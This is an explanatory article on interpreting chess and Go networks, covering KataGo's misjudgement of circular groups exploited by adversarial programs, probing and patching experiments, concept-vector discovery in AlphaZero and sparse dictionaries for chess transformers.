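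The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other 17%.

Patching was also easier than it would be in Go because the researchers used a version of the chess network that they had retrained to work from the current position alone, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains. Leela Zero receives the seven previous boards as well, so anyone who adds a breaker has to decide when it was played.

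### When the answer is there but the move is wrong

The same chess transformer sometimes looks ahead correctly and then plays a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the puzzles that middle layers solve but the full network gets wrong. The network still represented the winning line on these puzzles. The third move's destination remained unusually important, and a probe could identify the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

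The researchers measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that improve Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats, and found that the late layers shifted from attack to caution. In 87.3% of the failures, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually ranked a quiet move higher.

To test whether this shift caused the failures, they added a vector to the activations after layer 13, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

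When the researchers ran the self-play search on the failed puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network was not copying the search's caution either. Training on these positions would have rewarded the correct move, but they probably never came up. A preference for safe moves, which works in most games, apparently carried over to positions where it was wrong.

Nobody has shown that a convolutional Go network overrides a correct ladder judgement in this way. The late layers whose contributions oppose the rest in Du's work are one place to look, and channel 118 allows a direct test. On boards where Leela Zero starts a broken ladder, a researcher could first check whether the channel registers the ladder breaker. If it doesn't, copying in the channel's activations from a board where it does should prevent the mistake. If the channel registers the breaker and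 the network plays the ladder anyway, the fault lies in the later layers, and removing their contributions one at a time would show which are responsible.

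## Testing life and death: why circular groups are misjudged

A network's mistakes can reveal which concept it has learned. Two definitions of a safe group may agree on almost every position in the training games, so only the rare positions where they disagree show which one the network uses. In 2022, researchers who trained a program to beat KataGo found such positions for life and death. They contain a circular group, a connected chain of stones that closes on itself around other stones. KataGo often rates such a group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it, a danger most human players would see.

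### What strong players count

Strong players, and probably strong networks, count a group's "fighting liberties", the moves an opponent would realistically need to capture it. Suppose one of a group's two liberties is an eye, and the other is a point where an opposing stone would be in atari unless the opponent first played a move to connect it to safety. Capturing the group then takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which opposing group the group is racing against, and a ko can make it something other than a whole number.

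Wu therefore recommends studying eyes first, because a probe only needs to distinguish zero, one, and two or more eyes, and a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. A network that counts too many eyes should confidently rate a dead group as alive, whereas the effect of counting too many liberties depends on the neighbouring groups. Even a group with many liberties is dead if it has no eyes and every group around it is safe.

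### A program that beats only KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program with a method much like self-play, except that the attacker always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first succeeded by making KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

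In a typical game, the second attacker places a small group that looks dead inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move at move 189, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

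| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits per move. The attacker also loses to beginners, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, after more than 2,300 public games on an online server. Its wins against KataGo must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

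At an earlier stage of its training, the attacker exploited a different weakness. It surrounded a large group, not always a circular one, with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo, playing without search, would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, which let the attacker capture everything. KataGo's inputs mark groups that have exactly two liberties, but the network apparently did not compute how its own move would change that count. Unlike the attack on circular groups, this attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

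### The same error in other programs

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search assumed the opponent was KataGo, so it kept mispredicting the two programs' moves. The low win rates therefore don't show that these programs judge circular groups better than KataGo does. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 article about the attack, Wu reports testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand on selected positions. All three badly misjudged circular groups. FAR.AI's page *Vision transformer* also lists SAI, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs the attack can beat.

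People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it searched 100,000 positions per move. The error therefore extends beyond one exact sequence of moves and one program.

### Counting around a loop

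Wu's explanation is that the networks count liberties or eyes by passing totals along a chain of stones, and that this method fails when the chain forms a loop. The diagram below is a made-up example showing part of a board on which White holds everything outside the diagram.

```
    A B C D E F G H J
 7  O O O O . O O O O
 6  O X X X X X X X O
 5  O X O O O O O X O
 4  . X O . O . O X O
 3  O X O O O O O X O
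 2  O X X X X X X X .
 1  O O O O O O O O O
```

Black's ring has 20 stones and three liberties, at E7, A4 and J2. The white group inside is alive because it has eyes at D4 and F4. Black has no eyes and no way out, so the ring is dead.

Now suppose some channels hold, at every stone, the number of liberties found so far in each direction along the chain. A network could update these totals as follows:

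1. At each stone, count the liberties directly next to it.
2. With each convolution, take the total from the neighbouring stone on one side, add this stone's own liberties, and make the result available to the neighbour on the other side. Do the same in the opposite direction.
3. For the group's total, add the stone's own liberties to the totals arriving from all directions.

If the stone at B2 were White instead of Black, the ring would be an open chain of 19 stones with the same three liberties, and the group inside would still be surrounded. The table shows the total at E6 for the open chain and the closed ring.

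| Steps in each direction | Open chain | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 |
| 40 | 3 | 13 |

In the open chain, the totals stop growing once they include the stones at both ends. Branches cause no trouble either, because each branch also ends somewhere. In the ring, the totals never reach an end. After *k* steps in each direction, the count at any stone covers 2*k* + 1 stones, so in a ring of *n* stones with *L* liberties, the average count is

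$$\frac{(2k+1)\,L}{n}$$

which exceeds the true number as soon as 2*k* + 1 is greater than *n*. For this ring, that takes ten steps, or about five residual blocks.

The same method would miscount eyes. If the ring had one eye, the stone on the far side would receive a count of one from each direction, for a total of two. Since a group with two eyes is alive, the method would judge the ring to be alive.

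To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it has already included. Wu compares its failure to do so to a common programming mistake, in which a routine explores connected points without marking those it has visited. Such a routine works on branching structures but circles endlessly on loops. Training puts little pressure on the network to learn the harder method, since large loops matter in fewer than 0.1% of natural games by Wu's estimate. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and fit within the reach of a few layers, so the network can learn them as shapes.

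Even when a large loop occurs, the wrong method often gives the right answer. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu mentions the "two-headed dragon", a circular group that lives with two eyes that would be false in an ordinary group but are real here because the loop connects the stones around each eye. Wu had already seen Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge such groups a couple of years before the attack.

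### How good is the evidence?

Wu thinks this account is more than 70% likely to be broadly right, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from the networks' outputs. KataGo misjudges many positions with a large loop, and editing the board to break the loop usually makes its judgement normal, even if the inner group remains surrounded. It makes no difference whether the loop's liberties lie outside it or between it and the inner group.

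*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether this fully explains the error, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports the explanation, because they contain no large loop. The reply is convincing that large loops trigger the error, but a network could react to loops without miscounting anything. Circular groups in natural games often live, so the network may have learned that a group surrounding another is safe.

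KataGo's inputs include liberty counts up to three, so it would receive the correct count for the ring in the diagram. If its only error were overcounting liberties, its judgement should improve once the ring had three left. The late collapse in its estimates better fits an error about eyes, since a living group with two small eyes may also have only two liberties.

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing. This suggests that the network doesn't use exactly the simple counting method above. Strong players treat some stones with a gap between them as connected when the opponent can't separate them, and a network may pass its totals across such gaps too.

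The researchers also compared activations in KataGo's 40-block network on pairs of boards where changing or moving one or two stones opened the loop but left the best move and the true status of every group the same. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed over the whole board. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo trained on circular groups. These channels showed no unusual difference in a control pair where the loop was already broken on both boards.

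This is a useful lead, but the researchers only compared activations and did not replace any, so they did not show that these channels cause the error. They suggest that the error may originate elsewhere. The difference also covers the whole board, which looks more like a change in the expected winner than a count of eyes along a chain. It was fainter in a pair where the circular group was safe and its owner was winning, as one would expect if the channels reflected the expected result.

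### An experiment that would test the explanation

A combination of probing and activation patching could test whether eye counts really circulate:

1. Compose pairs of boards with a closed and a broken loop, and vary the loop's length and the number of eyes.
2. On ordinary branching groups, train a probe at every layer to predict the number of eyes in the whole group from the activations at one of its stones.
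3. Apply the same probe to the paired boards without retraining it. Wu's explanation predicts correct counts for broken loops and excessive counts for closed ones, with the excess appearing in later layers when the loop is longer.
4. Run the network on the closed loop, but replace the activations along a short stretch of it, in every layer, with those from the broken loop. This should stop the totals from circulating, lower the count elsewhere on the ring, and correct the evaluation.
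5. Replace equally many activations elsewhere on the board as a control.

If the network had only learned that surrounding groups are usually safe, the probe's count should not grow from layer to layer. Step 4 is necessary because a probe trained on branching groups might give strange readings on loops for reasons unrelated to the network's choice of move.

Leela Zero would be the better network for a version of the test that counts liberties, since its inputs don't include them. For a version that counts eyes, KataGo would work too, and the channels in layer 26 are an obvious place to look for the later effects of the count.

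### Adding circular groups to the training games

If the error comes only from a lack of examples, adding examples should fix it. Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play games, at first about 0.08%, from positions with circular groups. Wu chose many of these positions to contrast versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search.

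But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing circular groups, though it built them differently. Against the original network, its win rate fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so the changes were specific to the new opponent.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the attack on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For the first, they trained a copy of KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. For the second, they trained a transformer by self-play.

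| Network | Defence | Visits per move | Wins by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of training with circular groups | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | About 17 months of such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Copy of KataGo | Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | A different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used circular groups. The copy of KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, usually in over 95% of games when it searched 256 positions per move. The next attacker then found a variation, such as a smaller group inside the ring. People barely notice these differences and find all the variations about equally easy to handle. If KataGo had learned to count eyes correctly on any loop, the size of the inner group should hardly have mattered.

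Training on circular groups did make attacks harder to find. Another attacker, trained from an earlier starting point with less than 5% of the copy's computation, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The 18% share of games suggests that quantity is not the main problem. Fights around a loop can differ in the loop's length, its eyes and the state of every neighbouring group, and each attacker produces only a narrow range of these combinations.

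### Is convolution to blame?

The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also misjudges circular groups, which suggests that the error isn't due only to convolution, where information can travel around a loop only from neighbour to neighbour. The transformer learned from its own games, not from those of a convolutional network, so it can't have inherited the weakness. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. In a position with a circular group on an 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning although Black was winning. Changing one stone to break the loop lowered White's estimated chance to 1.7%.

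The result rules out convolution as a necessary cause, but it doesn't rule out Wu's counting explanation. In a transformer, each point can use information from every other point, but the network still has to work out which stones belong to the same group. It could do this by joining neighbouring parts of a group step by step, and could count the same part twice.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. A study by Ju and colleagues gives evidence against this. They compared two ten-block networks, both trained on a million games between strong human players. One used only residual blocks, while the other, a design they call ResTNet, had transformer blocks in place of three of the ten. They added an output to both networks for the final owner of each point and tested them on games with circular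 groups.

| Measure | Residual blocks only | With transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in ownership | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Successful attacks | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Accuracy of a ladder probe | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The purely residual network made the familiar error even though it was trained without self-play. Large loops are rare in human games too, so their rarity is more likely than self-play to be the common cause. But both networks learned from the same games, so the difference between them comes from the architecture. Transformer blocks apparently make a better method easier to learn from scarce examples, though the all-transformer network shows that they don't guarantee a network will learn it.

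The ownership output runs from −1 to 1, so a confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4 and an undecided one has a squared error of 1. If the error was measured on the circular groups and every prediction was either completely right or completely wrong, the first network would be wrong about 65% of the time and the second about 27%. These figures are close to the rates of successful attacks, so the second network probably still misjudges some circular groups outright.

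The attack rates come from 720 games, but these started from only 24 positions, each played 30 times. Each position already contained a circular group, so the sample of circular groups is much smaller than 720. The positions appear to come from the games on FAR.AI's page *Cyclic attack*, in which one version of the attacker plays a single KataGo network, with and without the rule against early passing. The attacker was not trained against either new network. In the study by Tseng and colleagues, such training raised the attacker's win rate against the transformer from an occasional win to 78%, so 23.91% probably underestimates what a specially trained attacker could achieve.

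### What the ladder probe and attention maps add

The same two networks also differed on ladders. Ju and colleagues collected about 1.66 million ladders from human games. In half of them, the chased stones could escape. They froze each network, trained a new output to predict the result, and tested it on 166,500 other ladders. An output above 0.5 counted as "escapes", one below −0.5 as "captured", and anything in between as wrong. The residual network's 59.15% may therefore reflect many undecided cases, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing.

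The gap of 21 percentage points suggests that transformer blocks make the result of a ladder easier to read. However, Ju and colleagues report no baseline from untrained networks. One would be useful because even random attention combines information from distant points, and the new output could learn to use it. They also did not test whether either network uses the information when it chooses a move.

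For a more direct view, the researchers plotted attention maps, which show how strongly one point draws on every other. One map highlights white stones across the whole board that survive to the end of the game. Another highlights areas that neither player has secured. A third, for the first move of an escape, highlights three black stones under attack and the distant black stone they can connect to.

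These maps resemble concepts that players use. But each position has 4,332 maps (three transformer blocks × four attention components × 361 points), so some would probably match such concepts by chance, as with Leela Zero's channels. They need the same kind of check on new boards. Blocking the attention to the living stones would then show whether the network's evaluation depends on that attention.

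KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 makes these questions more pressing, but no one appears to have published a test of its new networks on circular groups. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis company AI Sensei, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but doesn't mention circular groups. Good results would be hard to attribute to the architecture, because KataGo's training games now include circular positions. A fair comparison would need a convolutional network trained on the same games, and a new attacker trained against each network.

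### A rule that almost never matters

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve loops but depends on superko, an extension of the ko rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo has one stone that the attacker could capture, and needlessly adds a second next to it. The attacker captures both. KataGo would normally capture the attacker's stone in return, but this would leave a single KataGo stone there, recreating the position from before it added the second. Superko forbids the move, and a group of the attacker's that had been dead becomes alive.

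The attacker that uses this trick won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. More search protects KataGo better against this trick than against circular groups, because the damage comes only two or three moves after the gift.

Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko setting. In more than 99.9% of positions, the exact version of the rule makes no difference. Similar shapes also occur in ordinary games after a different order of moves, where KataGo can legally recapture and the gift does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network has generalised from these harmless cases.

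This experiment is much cleaner than editing a circular group because it changes only the rule and leaves every stone in place. The ruleset is one of KataGo's inputs, so a probe could probably decode it easily from the early layers, even though changing it doesn't affect the network's move or evaluation in these positions.

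## Finding concepts that no one has labelled

A probe can find a concept only if someone has labelled it. McGrath and colleagues labelled 209 concepts in chess, but most of what AlphaZero's later blocks do remained unexplained. In Go, hardly anyone would have labelled circular groups before an attacking program started using them to win games. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to extract concepts without labels. These methods produce far more candidates than anyone can study, so most of the work is checking which ones are meaningful.

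### Splitting an evaluation into the effects of stones

One approach needs only the network's output. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, removed stones from a position in every possible combination and recorded how KataGo's evaluation changed. They express White's chance of winning, *p*, as *v* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero in an even game and positive when White is ahead. The effect of a set of stones *S* is

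$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where *v*(*T*) is the evaluation when only the stones in *T* remain out of those under study, and |*S*| is the number of stones in *S*. The formula measures what the stones in *S* do together, beyond what the smaller sets within *S* already do.

Suppose A is a white stone that Black can chase in a ladder, B is a white ladder breaker, and C is the black stone that starts the ladder. The evaluations below are invented.

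| Stones present | Evaluation | Effect of this set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0 |
| A and C | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.4 | 1.2 |

For A and C, the formula gives −1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = −1.0, because the ladder works and White loses a stone. For all three stones, it gives 0.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 − 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.2, because the breaker rescues that stone. The breaker has no extra effect when paired with only A or only C. The effects in the last column add up to 0.4, the evaluation of the full position.

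Each of these effects works like a logical AND, since it disappears when any stone in the set is missing. Zhou and colleagues also use OR effects, which remain if at least one stone in the set is present. If either of two white stones would save a corner worth 1 point of *v*, describing this takes three AND effects (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR effect.

The number of boards to evaluate doubles with each additional stone, so Zhou and colleagues studied ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and left the rest of the position unchanged. Ten stones require 1,024 evaluations, while twenty would require more than a million. The positions came from games that KataGo played against itself on a 19-by-19 board.

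In 50 positions, more than 90% of the AND and OR effects were weak, and 100 to 250 effects were usually enough to describe the evaluation of one position. Those effects also closely reproduced KataGo's evaluations of the boards with stones removed.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The full set of effects adds up to the right evaluation for any function, so only the small number of strong effects could be informative. But the fitting procedure looks for a description with few strong effects. It can divide each evaluation freely between AND and OR and adjust it by up to 0.38, enough to turn an even game into a 59% chance for White. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the simplicity comes from KataGo.

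Removing stones also creates strange positions. At first, most of the effects involved many stones. Zhou and colleagues traced this to boards where one colour had far more stones than the other. KataGo rarely trains on such boards, and its evaluation hardly changes once one side is far enough ahead. They corrected for this by subtracting a fitted value for each difference in stone count. Wu lists liberties, ladders and the last five moves among KataGo's other inputs, so removing one stone can change the input at many other points, and the recent moves may include a stone that is no longer there.

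### What professionals made of the shapes

Even 100 effects per position are too many for a person to learn from, so Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that occur together in many of them. They call such a group a coalition. Its score gives it a share of every effect that includes all its stones:

$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\,\big[I_{\mathrm{and}}(S)+I_{\mathrm{or}}(S)\big]$$

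Professional players helped choose 50 coalitions by hand and then interpreted the scores. Some scores matched the players' understanding. In one game, adding a particular white stone to a shape lowered White's score, and the players agreed that the stone had been a low-value move. Other scores puzzled them. In another game, three stones and a fourth scored 1.34 in White's favour, but the same three with a different fourth stone scored 1.71 in Black's favour.

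Zhou and colleagues hope that such cases contain new knowledge about Go. How the score divides up the effects could also explain some of them. In the ladder example, A and C have an effect of −1.0, but their coalition's score is −1.0 + ⅔ × 1.2 = −0.2, because it also includes two thirds of the credit for the ladder breaker. A player who looked only at the two stones would find that score hard to understand.

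The professionals were also co-authors and saw the scores before explaining them, which makes it easier to find a reason for any score. A better test would be to have other professionals rank the shapes before seeing the scores. Researchers could also place a shape on new boards and predict its effect there. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, effects of three stones carried over to a second position, but an effect of eight stones did not.

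The method does not use KataGo's activations, so it can show that the evaluation depends on a combination of stones, but not where or how the network computes this.

### Extracting directions from AlphaZero's search

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space. Like the weights of a linear probe, it scores each position on how strongly the concept is present. Probes learn such vectors from labels. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used AlphaZero's search in chess instead of labels. The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes the method and a test on grandmasters.

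The search provides a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse. If a concept motivates the preferred line, its score should be higher along that line. The researchers therefore look for the vector **v** that solves

$$\min \lVert \mathbf v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf v\cdot \mathbf z_t^{+}\;\ge\;\mathbf v\cdot \mathbf z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

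where **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and the worse line, and ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in **v**. Keeping this sum small sets most of the values to zero. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros meets the conditions, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.)

Suppose a layer has two activations. After one move, they are (3, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 3) in the worse one. After two moves, they are (2, 1.5) and (1, 1). The differences are (2, −1) and (1, 0.5). If the score must differ by at least 1 each time, the smallest solution is **v** = (1, 0), which ignores the second activation.

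A real layer has 16,384 activations, so a single pair of lines leaves many possible vectors. Schut and colleagues therefore add worse lines that branch off later in the preferred one. They skip pairs whose two lines get similar ratings from the search, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. For plans that prevent something, they reverse the inequality.

They applied the method to the last block and the policy head. They chose these layers by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. In the last block, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those from the grandmasters' games in 7,857. In the input planes the counts were almost equal (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's positions were not more varied as inputs.

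### Filtering for concepts that are new and teachable

Most vectors found this way are useless, because they describe a single position or something players already know. Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then applied two filters.

The teachability filter uses an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as a student:

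1. Find positions in which the vector scores the preferred line higher than a worse one at every step.
2. Choose the latest checkpoint that agrees with the final network's move in fewer than 20% of these positions.
3. Train this student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the positions.
4. Test it on the rest, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

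This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. For the concepts shown in the article, the student learned faster from the concept's own positions than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set, it did as well on new positions of the same type as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

The novelty filter compares how accurately the vector can be reconstructed from a combination of directions from AlphaZero's games and from a combination of directions from human games. A vector passes if AlphaZero's directions reconstruct it better, however many directions the researchers use. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

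Passing the novelty filter doesn't prove that a concept is unknown to people. Grandmasters may understand an idea they seldom get to play. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's own games, so they can probably be reconstructed somewhat better from those games than from human ones.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The final test involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new ones. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

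| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White could sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight, which would have lost if Black had not moved the pawn. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two of four.

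Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. However, an ordinary standard error across the concepts would be at least 0.32 for any eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

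The larger problem is the lack of a control group. Schut and colleagues mention that the players may simply have learned to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, and that the later puzzles may have been easier. The experiment with the AI student had a control, another student trained on random positions. A study with people could do the same by showing half of them AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Each grandmaster could also study one set of concepts and be tested on both that set and another. If the scores rose equally on both, the concepts themselves would not have caused the improvement.

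It is also not known exactly what the players learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the example positions for a concept have in common. To get some idea, they built a graph of how the new vectors relate to labelled concepts. The vector behind the bishop puzzle, for instance, is linked to space and recapturing pieces.

AlphaZero's chess network is convolutional, so the method should carry over to Go with few changes. The main change is that the vector should use the same 256 weights at every point, as a probe does, and the highest score on the board should count as the position's score. Researchers could then add the vector to the activations and check whether the network's output shifts towards the expected move.

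### Sparse dictionaries

A concept vector comes from a handful of positions. A sparse dictionary instead tries to describe all of a layer's activations at once. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which tests the method on models of chess and Othello, it approximates the activations **x** as

$$\mathbf x\approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i+\mathbf b$$

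Each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly it is active. There are usually many more features than activations, but only a few may be active at a time. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns both the directions and the rule for computing their strengths. Its loss is the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths.

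Suppose two activations have the values (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can reproduce the activations with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third can reproduce them alone with a strength of 2, so the penalty favours it. If (0.6, 0.8) stands for a single property of the position, such as a false eye, the dictionary has a direction for that property even though neither activation represents it on its own.

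The only published use of a sparse autoencoder on a convolutional network trained by self-play appears to be in chess. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies one to an older Leela Chess Zero network to compare good and bad lines of play. The autoencoder has one set of features for what the two lines share and another for what distinguishes them.

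The results were modest. Two of the features Poupart picked out seem to concern the safety of pieces and threats by rooks. But a probe that used all the features to tell good lines from bad ones had an F-score of only 0.578, where guessing would give about 0.5 if both kinds were equally common. The F-score combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A probe using only the features meant to distinguish the lines scored 0.566, and one using only the features meant to be shared scored 0.537, so the two sets of features were far from cleanly separated. Another 153 features were almost never active.

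### A chess transformer taken apart

The most complete attempt so far is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, a 2026 study of Leela Chess Zero's BT4. The researchers trained two sparse replacements for each of the network's 15 layers, one for the attention and one for the rest of the layer's computation. Each replacement receives the same input as the original component and is trained to reproduce its output, so it describes what the component computes as well as the activations it produces. Each is a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 30 may be active on a square, for a total of almost half a million features across the network.

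Three chess players rated samples of features from 1 to 5 by how consistent each feature's active squares were. Features outside the attention components averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73, and the network's individual neurons 2.05. The researchers also wrote rules for some of the features and checked them on many positions, measuring precision (the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule) and recall (the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active).

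| What the feature appears to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The destination of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Squares that an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The target of a checkmate threat by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple features match their rules very well, but recall is often low for the tactical ones, possibly because the dictionary splits one idea into several narrower features, each covering only some of the cases. The rule for checkmate threats, for example, may be broader than its feature. The table contains only features for which someone found a rule, and others remained uninterpretable. A dictionary can find candidate concepts without labels, but a person still has to work out what they mean.

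The researchers tested some interpretations by changing the features' activity. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When they copied the feature for the opposing rook's defence onto the pawn's square, the probability fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated the pawn as defended.

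They also switched off a feature that marked one of White's pawns, far from the checkmate, and the probability rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn itself from the board raised it to 91.7%. The close match is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn. It would have been hard to guess from the position that this pawn was lowering the probability.

These tests come from a detailed study of one position. The replacements reproduce more than 60% of the variation in every component's output, but in the worst cases the features could miss up to 40%. Some of the missing computation could affect the move.

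### A dictionary for Go

No one appears to have published a sparse dictionary for a convolutional Go network, but training one looks feasible. Each point on the board has 256 activations in a Leela Zero layer, which could be treated as one training example. A dictionary as large as BT4's relative to the number of activations would then have 4,096 features. BT4's dictionaries were trained on 800 million squares. Each Go position has 361 points, so about 2.2 million positions would give as many examples.

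Leela Zero can also be used to test a dictionary, because part of the answer is already known. Du found that, in the first five layers, channel 118 carries most of the information about ladder breakers for one direction. A dictionary for layer 4 should therefore contain one or more features that respond to these breakers. On a board with a breaker, switching those features off should raise the probability of the ladder move about as much as removing the stone itself. If the dictionary missed such a well-documented signal, we would have little reason to trust its less familiar features.

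Single channels should serve as a baseline for judging a dictionary. Many of Leela Zero's channels keep a recognisable role through much of the network, so a dictionary may add less there than it did in BT4, where the neurons were hard to interpret.

### Motifs proposed by language models

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) describes BinProp, a method that does not examine the network. BinProp asks a language model to propose motifs that separate good positions from bad ones. Each motif is a short computer program that returns true or false for a position. Press and Golubev score how well a motif separates the positions, and they state that this score does not measure whether the motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

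The Go dataset contains 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions from a database of games, as judged by KataGo. The language model proposes one motif at a time over 100 rounds and receives feedback on each. BinProp keeps a motif if it is true at least one percentage point more often in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't largely repeat a stronger motif. In chess, for example, the motif "ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones.

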